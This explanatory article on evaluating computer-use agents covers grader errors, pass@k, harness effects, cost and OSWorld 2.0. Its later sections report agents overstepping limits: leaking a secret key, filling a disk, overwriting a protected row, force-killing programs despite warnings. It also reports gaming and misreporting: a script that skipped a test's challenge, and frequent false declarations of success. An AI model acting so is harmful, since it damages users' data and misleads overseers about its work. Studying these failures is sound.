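Some of the problems were in the tasks' starting states. In one task, the agent had to insert a picture at the cursor, but the setup script sometimes tried to move the cursor down eight lines before the word processor had loaded, so the agent started in the wrong place. Other tasks sent agents to websites that blocked automated visitors, or asked for bookings on dates that were no longer available. Many graders depended on the exact structure of a web page and stopped working when its owner redesigned it.

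Where possible, the team changed the grader and not the task, so that old and new scores would remain roughly comparable. Graders now check a page's address instead of its structure, ignore dollar signs in spreadsheet cells and accept a range of shades when a task asks for a green background. The team also added correct solutions that the original developers had missed. It rewrote instructions only when it had to, and replaced some websites, for example swapping one ticket seller for another.

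Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser, which lowered the agent UI-TARS's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. The 13 tasks make up only 3.5% of the whole benchmark, so these faults alone could have lowered an agent's overall score by at most 3.5 points. XLANG Lab's new scores don't isolate the effect of the repairs, because the lab also ran the agents with new harnesses and several step budgets.

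Dong and colleagues examined 57 failures from the repaired version of OSWorld and found that the grader had still rejected correct work in eight of them. Most of the changes in the repair made the graders more lenient, so they reject less correct work but could accept some bad work. Only a review of passes would reveal those errors.

### The repair of WebArena

WebArena's graders have scored agents both too high and too low. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faulty matching and an unreliable model judge inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%, while Gan and colleagues found that the graders missed successes worth 5.45 to 8.49 points of GPT-5.5's score. These figures come from different agents, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a true score.

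*WebArena Verified* reports a review of all 812 WebArena tasks that clarified the instructions and introduced new graders. The agent now fills in a form instead of replying in free text. The form states whether the agent was retrieving, changing or navigating to something, whether it succeeded, and what it found. The grader then compares the data by type, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month.

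ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* gives an example of why specifying the form of an answer helps. One task is to give the full address of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. An agent on the leaderboard gave a long street address for Buffalo's airport and missed a second airport. In the new version, the agent has to give each airport's name, state and postcode, so a failure now reflects the missing airport rather than the style of the address.

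For tasks that change something on a website, the grader reads a log of the requests the browser sent to the site. This works even if the site's layout changes, and researchers can regrade old attempts without running the websites. On the one baseline agent that *WebArena Verified* tested, the new version reduced false failures by about 11%.

The log creates a new problem because the grader now looks for a particular browser request, which an agent that makes the same change another way never sends. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares an agent that calls websites' programming interfaces with one that uses a browser. To grade both fairly, it keeps the revised instructions but, for many tasks, returns to WebArena's older checks of the answer or final state. The repaired benchmark also isn't fully reproducible. *Web$hell* (2026) reports that 23 of the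 812 tasks couldn't run because a copy of Wikipedia they require was no longer available for download.

*Emergence WebVoyager* similarly revises WebVoyager. It reports that some tasks are ambiguous and that researchers ran the benchmark in different ways, and it introduces a version with standard procedures.

### Practices that the evidence supports

A state check is the best starting point when the program's data shows whether the agent succeeded. Developers can add a model judge for requirements visible only on the screen, provided they have compared its verdicts with human verdicts on similar attempts. They should report false passes and false fails separately, because the experiments with GPT-5.2 show that a judge can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

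Developers need to test graders on real attempts before release. The 76 errors that Wei and colleagues reported appeared only after a capable agent had worked through simple tasks. Developers can also test each grader on correct solutions reached in different ways, on attempts that narrowly fail, and on the result of doing nothing.

After release, a benchmark's developers should review random samples of both passes and failures. With 100 attempts in each sample, they can estimate an error rate of around 10% to within about six points. If an agent scores above 80%, they should review the passes first, because passes outnumber failures by more than four to one and the same error rate among them therefore changes the score more.

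Such reviews depend on complete records. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that OSWorld grades only the final state, so reviewers need the screenshots and actions to see how the agent reached it. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases of wrongly rejected work instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10.

Developers should publish the original score next to the corrected one, as Gan and colleagues did, and state which version of the tasks and graders they used. *WebArena Verified* describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, but ServiceNow's documentation lists 258, so a score on that subset means little without a version number.

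## What a single success rate leaves out

Even with a perfect grader, a success rate is only an average over many attempts. An agent that scores 80% may pass the same tasks every time or different ones each time. It may take one minute per task or twenty, and it may score 60% in another harness.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run an agent several times on each task use two measures. One is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

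pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds on 80% of independent attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) is over 99.99%, and its chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8) is about 17%. Pass@8 matters to a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep one that passes the tests, while pass^8 matters to an airline whose agent gets the same request from eight customers.

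In practice nobody knows p. Researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and average these estimates over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that the simple formula consistently underestimates pass@k when an observed success rate is used in place of p. Suppose an agent passes a task in three of five runs. The simple formulas give 84% for pass@2 and 36% for pass^2. But of the ten possible pairs of runs, one contains two failures and three contain two successes, so the better estimates are 90% and 30%.

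Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. The simulated customer words the same request differently each time, so pass^8 partly measures how well an agent handles changes in wording. These scores are now outdated, and later releases have corrected the retail and airline tasks, according to *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages.

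If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2% rather than 25%. It must have been almost certain to succeed on some tasks and much less likely to on others.

In a more extreme case, Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs and six tasks in none.

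| | Observed | If every task had the average chance |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Success on all five | 84.0% | 50.4% |
| Success on at least one of five | 88.0% | Over 99.99% |

Someone who knew only the average would greatly underestimate the agent's consistency and overestimate the benefit of retrying. The six tasks that always failed may be too hard for the agent, or their graders may be wrong. Repeated runs identify which tasks to inspect but can't determine why they failed.

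### Why the same agent passes and then fails

Older agents were much less consistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 on OSWorld with the Agent S3 harness. The agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks but every time on about 36%, so it passed some attempts and failed others on about 42%.

They then tested possible causes, running each task three times. The last column of the table divides pass^3 by the success rate on a single attempt. *SEATauBench* uses this ratio, which is 1 for a perfectly consistent agent, to separate consistency from ability.

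| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 0.79 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 0.70 |

One likely cause of inconsistent results is that a language model usually picks each piece of text partly by chance. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned off this randomness for three smaller models, two became more consistent and one became less so, and all three still passed some tasks only some of the time. The desktop also varies somewhat between runs. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to it that didn't affect the tasks, Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

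Unclear instructions mattered more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the grader would check, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. In another test, a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failed attempt and allowed up to five retries, and GPT-5's pass^3 reached 63.2%. With the same number of retries but no explanation, it reached 55.7%. Kimi gained even more from the explanations, rising from 35.7% to 63.4%.

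Both kinds of help drew on the grading scripts, so some of the gain comes from resolving ambiguities in OSWorld's tasks. An agent that interprets "align the text box" differently on two runs may be making a reasonable choice each time, and in real use it could ask the user what they meant.

The agent's choice of strategy is a third cause, and the evidence on it is mixed. After two rounds in which the agent received a plan based on its earlier runs, GPT-5's pass^3 rose further, from 57.6% to 65.1%, while Claude's fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude often worked through code and that their system for reviewing the earlier runs had trouble detecting the code's effects.

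An agent can also get the same result each time in very different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures the consistency of outcomes, of the path taken and of the resources used. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to clean up a list of film titles. It passed all five times, but took between two and seven turns. The longest run, in which it entered formulas for successive rows, took 97 seconds, while the shortest took 40 seconds because it filled the whole column at once.

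### Where an attempt went wrong

A grader that checks only the finished work gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first of nine stages and to one that fails at the last. *OSWorld-Pro*, which Nvidia researchers released in September 2026, breaks its 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and the agent has to complete each task's subgoals in order. Human annotators labeled each step of recorded attempts, noting which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. They produced 67,264 labels in more than 5,000 hours.

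That is far too slow for testing every new model, so GPT-5.6 Sol labels new attempts. A task counts as complete if the agent achieves every subgoal the human annotators considered possible.

Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The open-weight model MiniMax M3 completed 28.9%, compared with 75.2% on OSWorld. The gap between the two models grew from eight points to 47, a large difference that their OSWorld scores didn't show. The closer marking isn't necessarily the reason for the lower scores, because the tasks also involve more programs (3.45 on average instead of 1.34) and some run on unusual versions of Linux.

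The step labels help locate what the success rate leaves out. The table gives the share of each kind of action that advanced a subgoal, and the average number of steps a model spent on each completed subgoal and each impossible one.

| Model | Clicks | Drags and mouse moves | Keyboard | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
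| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 8.7 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

MiniMax M3 often chose a target but missed it when clicking, for example when it tried to close a window. Claude Sonnet 5 clicked well but was poor at dragging, and it kept working on impossible subgoals for about 40 steps. These problems need different fixes, but a success rate wouldn't reveal them. It can also hide problems in tasks that a model passes. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

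These percentages are less certain than they look. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on whether an agent completed a subgoal match the human labels 94.1% of the time, almost as often as a second person's do (95.6%). But the first three columns depend on its judgments of whether a single step made progress, and it is much worse at those. MiniMax M3's 50-point deficit in clicking is surely real, but the differences of a few points between the leading models may not be.

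Counting subgoals can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the possible subgoals than Claude Opus 5 (93.1% to 85.6%) but slightly fewer whole tasks (74.8% to 75.7%). GPT-5.6 Sol probably missed one or two subgoals in many tasks. The same reversal can occur between the binary completion and partial scores on OSWorld 2.0.

### Time and cost

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, worked out the shortest sequence of actions that a person would need for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks. They used it to calculate a score that rewards short solutions:

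WES = (average of r × h / a) × (1 − f / S)

For each task, r is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, h is the number of steps the person took and a is the number the agent took. The second bracket is a penalty for taking many steps on failed tasks, where f is the average number of steps on those tasks and S is the step budget. The best of 16 agents succeeded on 41.4% of tasks but had a weighted score of 15.6%. The weighted score falls to 9.6% if actions that a person could do from one view of the screen count as a single step.

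The paper summarises this by saying that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. That overstates the number of extra steps, because the two figures are 41.4% divided by 15.6% and by 9.6%, and so include the penalty for failed tasks. If failed attempts used half the step budget on average, an efficiency of about 75% on the successful tasks would produce the 15.6%.

The agents were slow. One took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds. Most of the time went to model calls for planning and checking the work. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the harness sent the model the entire history at each step. Another agent, asked to make Bing the default search engine, clicked in the wrong part of the screen for 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

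Models have become much faster since then. At its low setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90 seconds per task in Aggarwal and colleagues' five runs. The students who set OSWorld's human score took a median of 112 seconds per task on the full set.

To compare agents fairly, Aggarwal and colleagues run them all on identical virtual machines. They time each agent from when it gets the instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, so setup and grading don't count. On OSWorld, Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting matched the score of GPT-6 Astra at its high setting but took 4.4 times as long.

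Agents with the same score and speed can differ in cost. On OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting and GPT-6 Astra at its highest both scored 91.6%, with partial credit, in about 127 seconds per task, but Gemini cost $0.11 per task and GPT-6 Astra $0.71. On 52 longer tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Gemini scored 35.3% and GPT-6 Astra 76.9% at the same settings. A company with long tasks would therefore choose poorly if it picked the cheaper model based on its OSWorld result.

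A lower reasoning setting isn't always faster. When the researchers raised an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from low to medium reasoning, its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6% and its average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds. At the low setting, it wrote less but kept repeating actions that didn't work, and needed 56 turns instead of 32.5.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* for always reporting cost, because developers can buy a higher score by letting an agent try repeatedly, without improving its design. They compared three elaborate coding agents that had top results on HumanEval with simple methods. One simple method called GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests supplied with the problem. It was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost more than 50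 times as much.

Retrying works well on HumanEval because the agent can stop once its code passes the example tests. An agent operating a website rarely has such a signal, and it may already have sent an email during a failed attempt. GPT-6 Astra's five runs suggest that retries would hardly improve its results anyway.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against cost to find the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on both. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the most expensive model was on this frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. The frontier also depends on whether usage is measured in tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it in three of eight benchmarks with tokens, but only once with dollars. A researcher may prefer tokens or computing power because prices change, but a buyer needs the price.

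### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is an interaction benchmark of abstract, turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports two results for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations.

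| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

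OpenAI argues that its settings are the fairer test because it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products. It says a harness that discards the reasoning tests a setup that nobody uses. ARC Prize wants to test every company's models through the same minimal interface, so that differences in scores come from the models. It believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. But it accepts that how well a model performs with its developer's tools is also a legitimate question, and it now publishes both results with labels.

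Publishing scores from both harnesses is the right solution, since a customer and a researcher comparing models need different numbers. But comparing one model's score on one harness with another model's score on the other is misleading. OpenAI's launch table lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, and only a footnote mentions that the newer model used a different harness. The 7.8% comes from the official harness, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The gain on the same harness is therefore about 55 percentage points rather than 92, which is still very large.

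Harness effects are just as much of a problem on interface benchmarks, because the better harness can change with the model's reasoning setting. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the small model GPT-5.6 Luna on OSWorld in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and a simple one that calls the model directly. At low reasoning, the model scored 75.6% with Codex and 61.8% with the simple harness. At medium, it scored 67.6% with Codex and 75.6% with the simple harness, so no fixed correction could convert scores from one harness to the other.

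### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its developers could have written, and a different selection would have produced a different score. For a success rate s on n tasks, the usual 95% interval is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, with a margin of error of about 7.6 points, or a range of 13% to 28%.

Running the same tasks again does little to narrow the margin of error. Aggarwal and colleagues report GPT-6 Astra's partial score over five runs as 90.8% ± 1.8%, but that range covers only the variation between runs. If the 50 tasks were a random sample, the completion rate of 87.2% would have a margin of about 9.3 points after one run and still about 9 after five. Nearly all of that margin comes from variation between tasks, so only adding more tasks would reduce it substantially.

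Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise, because both face the same easy and hard ones. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks on which both sides get the same result. If b tasks favour one side and c favour the other, the test calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's test compares two agents on the same tasks by counting the tasks that only one of them passes. It squares the difference between the two agents' counts and divides by their sum. If the agents were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose agent A passes 160 of 200 tasks and agent B passes 172. If B alone passes 14 tasks and A alone passes two, the value is 9, which is strong evidence that B is better. If B alone passes 36 and A alone passes 24, the value is only 2.4, and the same six-point lead could easily be luck. Readers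 can't calculate this value from two percentages, so developers need to publish the result for each task.

Running a full benchmark repeatedly takes a long time. Aggarwal and colleagues chose their 50 tasks from 295 so that models' scores would stay close to their scores on the full set, and running the 50 takes only 15% of the time. For models not used in the selection, the estimates of the full-set score were off by 2.2 points on average. With 49 or 51 tasks, the same method was off by more than four points, so the smaller error with 50 is probably partly luck. A subset like this is good enough for tracking large improvements but not for ranking the leading models.

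### What a score report should state

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate instead of merging them into one grade, and fixing the minimum acceptable results before testing begins. Both ideas make sense outside finance. An agent that is cheap and fast shouldn't be able to make up for duplicate bank transfers that way. For an interface benchmark, a useful report would give:

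- the model and its reasoning setting, the harness, the tools, the step budget, and the versions of the tasks and graders;
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, with a margin of error that covers the choice of tasks;
- the success rate on one attempt, on all k attempts and on at least one of k, with the same k for every agent;
- the time and the dollar cost per task, including failed attempts, and the date of the prices;
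- the result for each task, the failures that recur, and any harm the agent did along the way, with complete records of the attempts.

A report can give most of this in a few lines. For the five runs described above, it would state that GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning in Codex with a limit of 500 steps, completed an average of 87.2% of 50 selected OSWorld tasks, give or take 9 points. The model completed 84% of the tasks in every run and 88% in at least one run, in an average of 90 seconds. The report would also list the six tasks the model never completed.

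## What stays hard when tasks take hours

OSWorld's tasks are too short to show whether an agent can handle work that takes hours, so XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. They include claiming travel expenses, filling in a visa application and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing.

### How OSWorld 2.0 works

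The agent still uses a virtual desktop, but many tasks also involve websites that the developers host themselves. These 31 sites include an email service, a bank, a team chat and a reimbursement portal. Unlike live sites, they stay the same between runs, and the grader can read their data at the end. Most have invented names because, according to *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent that closes a tab might otherwise end up on the real Gmail.

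About 90% of the benchmark's tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned unfamiliar programs from tutorials and drew ideas from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were too expensive to use at scale. Language models generated many more, but these often combined unrelated operations. The benchmark therefore mostly reflects how well-prepared outsiders understand professional work.

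In ten tasks, new messages change the requirements partway through. In six, the agent has to notice that something is missing or wrong and ask a simulated user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays this user and answers only from facts the developers wrote for the task, which keeps the answers consistent between runs.

Corrections during a task and questions from the agent both make a benchmark more realistic, but they need careful design. If a correction arrives at a fixed time, a fast agent may have already finished, so it is better to send it when the agent reaches a certain point in the task. Benchmarks should also penalize questions, since an agent could otherwise do well by asking about everything.

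The grader checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, in any order. Programs make most of these checks. Model judges decide 11.5% of the total score, and never more than half of the score for a single task. The judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with people on 98.5% of checkpoints on saved states from 20 tasks.

Before release, a coding agent wrote tests for each grader, two people completed each task, and several leading agents attempted it. The developers looked for cases where a grader had given undeserved credit or rejected good work. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route, a grader that checks only the stops would wrongly accept a driving route.

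The human times are rough because annotators gave ranges such as "2–5 hours" and the developers combined the midpoints. Two people completed each task, which shows that it is possible but doesn't measure how often a typical professional would pass every checkpoint.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended an AI conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the costs reimbursed. The instruction mentions receipts in the inbox, charges in the bank account, an open guideline and an earlier claim with the user's personal details.

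The paper follows one attempt through five applications. The agent began with the guideline, which gives an account code for each type of cost, such as 10120 for conference airfare. In the inbox it found flight tickets and two Airbnb receipts. One receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so an agent could copy any of several wrong amounts. At step 139, the agent opened the earlier claim to find the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. At step 249, it compared the receipts with the bank's records.

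The agent then wrote a Python script to assemble three evidence documents, filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim at step 492. During the task, a new email can change the claim, and the agent is supposed to ask the user if the evidence is inconsistent.

The attempt earned a partial score of 0.76 but counts as a failure under binary completion. The agent made a small mistake in the location for a daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. A finance office might well return such a claim, and the user would have to find the mistakes.

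No single step is difficult for a model that can read a receipt, but the agent reads the account codes at step 9 and needs them for a form it opens at step 290, dozens of screens later.

### The first results

The table shows runs with a limit of 500 steps. In some runs, the model could send several actions in one step.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
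|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |

A full run with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $7,800. Including failed attempts, the cost per completed task was about $350 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $200 for GPT-5.5.

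The step budget affected some models much more than others. Snorkel AI, a company that supported the benchmark's development, publishes results for three budgets on a leaderboard also titled *OSWorld 2.0*. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, scored 4.6% with a budget of 150 steps and 13.9% with 500. GPT-5.5 scored 13% with both budgets. It ran out of steps or time in only one of 108 attempts, so its problem was stopping too early.

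Completion fell as tasks got longer:

| Time for a skilled person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row come from only 17 tasks. An agent with a 10% chance of completing each one would still fail all 17 about one time in six. The comparison also leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time.

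### Why partial scores rise before completion

The formula for a chain of steps also applies to checkpoints. If an agent meets each of 27 checkpoints independently with probability q, its expected partial score is q, but its chance of completing the task is q²⁷:

| Partial score | Chance of completion |
|---|---|
| 55% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 25% |
| 99% | 76% |

An agent could therefore raise its partial score from 0% to 90% and still complete almost no tasks, then complete most tasks at 99%.

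Real checkpoints aren't independent. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks, far more than the formula predicts, because it did some tasks perfectly and others badly. If c is the completion rate and s the partial score, the average score on unfinished tasks is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

which is 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. The paper describes strict completion as the hard "last mile", but on average its unfinished attempts were less than halfway there. The expense claim, at 76%, was better than a typical failure.

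Binary completion matters to someone who wants to delegate a task, while the partial score helps distinguish between weak agents that complete almost nothing. Epoch AI charts binary completion and keeps partial scores in its data file. OpenAI's launch tables give only the partial score.

### Ten kinds of difficulty

The developers labelled each task with one or more of ten challenge types. The last two columns show average partial scores.

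| Challenge type | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Reconcile facts from several places | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Place, measure or time things exactly | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Find necessary facts that the instruction omits | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keep many records correct | 52.5% | 50.6% |
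| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Decide which contradictory source to trust | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | Edit images, sound, video or 3D models | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Tutorial following | 22 | Apply a guide, video or earlier example | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | Change plans when new messages arrive | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | Act on a screen that keeps moving | 36.1% | 57.8% |
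| Proactive interaction | 6 | Notice a gap and ask the user | 52.0% | 43.1% |

A low score on one type of challenge doesn't prove that the challenge caused the failures, because an agent may fail a task before reaching it. The researchers therefore read the attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each attempt one of three labels for every challenge in the task.

"Handled" means that the agent faced the challenge and dealt with it, and "blocked" means that it failed because of the challenge. For example, GPT-5.5 was blocked on a puzzle game because it kept dragging pieces to the wrong places. "Untested" covers attempts that never reached the challenge or took a shortcut past it. GPT-5.5 passed a browser game about jumping over obstacles by inserting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so the attempt did not test how well it reacts to a moving screen.

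From these labels, the paper concludes that agents are worst at recovering and maintaining hidden state, meaning facts about the task that aren't on the screen or in the instruction. It lists implicit-state inference, multi-item tracking, conflict disambiguation and dynamic environments as the lowest-scoring types. But this doesn't fit its own averages, in which Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest on moving screens, tutorials, visual precision and media editing. The conclusion therefore depends on the labels, which are more direct evidence of causes than the averages but involve judgement about a single attempt per task.

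The paper is also too pessimistic about moving screens. It calls some of these tasks "structurally impossible" for agents that work from separate screenshots, and gives a moving pop-up on a hotel site as an example. Yet it labels Claude Opus 4.7 as having handled that pop-up.

### Missed messages, unasked questions and unrepaired errors

A purchase-order task shows how an agent can lose track of its instructions. Acting as an accountant, the agent has to apply a manager's rules, posted in a team chat, to a list of requests. While the agent works, the manager makes an exception for a camera. A later message raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier, which invalidates decisions that were correct an hour earlier.

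Both leading models failed. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed a late approval for a colleague's software purchase.

Asking for help is a separate difficulty. In the visa task, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user and submitted a corrected certificate. In the attempt the paper describes in detail, the agent also questioned the new certificate, partly because it was in a hidden folder under a random name. The concern was sensible, but the odd location was probably a side effect of how the benchmark delivers files from its simulated user, and a real user wouldn't create that problem.

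Agents spent under 7% of their effort on recovery and repair, even though they made many mistakes. GPT-5.5, used as an annotator with human checks, labeled 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts and 83% of its own as stopping too early or wrongly declaring success. It also marked unproductive cycles of retrying in 91% of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts and 56% of its own. Agents often reacted when something went wrong, but much of that effort didn't fix the problem.

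The same annotations raise doubts about the scores. In 40% of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts and 43% of GPT-5.5's, a mismatch between the task and what the environment or grader recorded may have contributed to the failure. This label includes expired sessions and missing files, so these percentages don't measure how often the grader was wrong. But even the successful visa application lost points, which the paper attributes to the grader's failure to match equivalent values. The June completion rates may therefore be somewhat too low.

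### Code, clicks and side effects

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar partial scores but worked very differently. GPT-5.5 mainly used code, programming interfaces or direct file edits in 77 of the 108 tasks (71%, though the paper's main text gives 78%), and mainly used the visible interface in five. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly used code in 15 tasks, mainly used the interface in 29, and combined the two in 51.

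GPT-5.5 scored higher on visual precision, perhaps because a script can put an object at exact coordinates. Code was less useful when the task required a particular kind of file. When asked to reproduce an animated transition in a presentation, GPT-5.5 made a series of images that looked similar, but the user needed editable objects. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher on tasks that required asking the user questions, but there were only six such tasks, so the difference could easily be chance.

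Eight safety checks on a subset of the tasks test for harm that the main score can miss. One task was to finish a healthcare project and upload it to a code-sharing site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks but also uploaded a secret access key that it had seen in one of the files. Another agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of free space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

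The researchers also found that GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 45. Some of these actions, such as closing a frozen program by force, would be reasonable for a technician. Others could destroy work, as when an agent repeatedly killed an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. An agent could cause such losses even when it completes the task.

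Newer models may be safer. On computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports unwanted outcomes in 2.4% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. However, this test is internal and uses different tasks from OSWorld 2.0.

### Scores since June

The developers changed tasks and grading in a second release on 8 August 2026 and warn that scores are comparable only within a release. Later results also differ in who ran the test, the tasks used and the metric published. Steel.dev, which tracks results from several companies, supplies the figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and for Sai, an agent from the company Simular. The other figures come from the benchmark's paper, Snorkel AI and OpenAI.

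| Agent | Run by | Release and tasks | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | June, all tasks | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Sai | Simular | Not stated | 28.3% | 73.0% |
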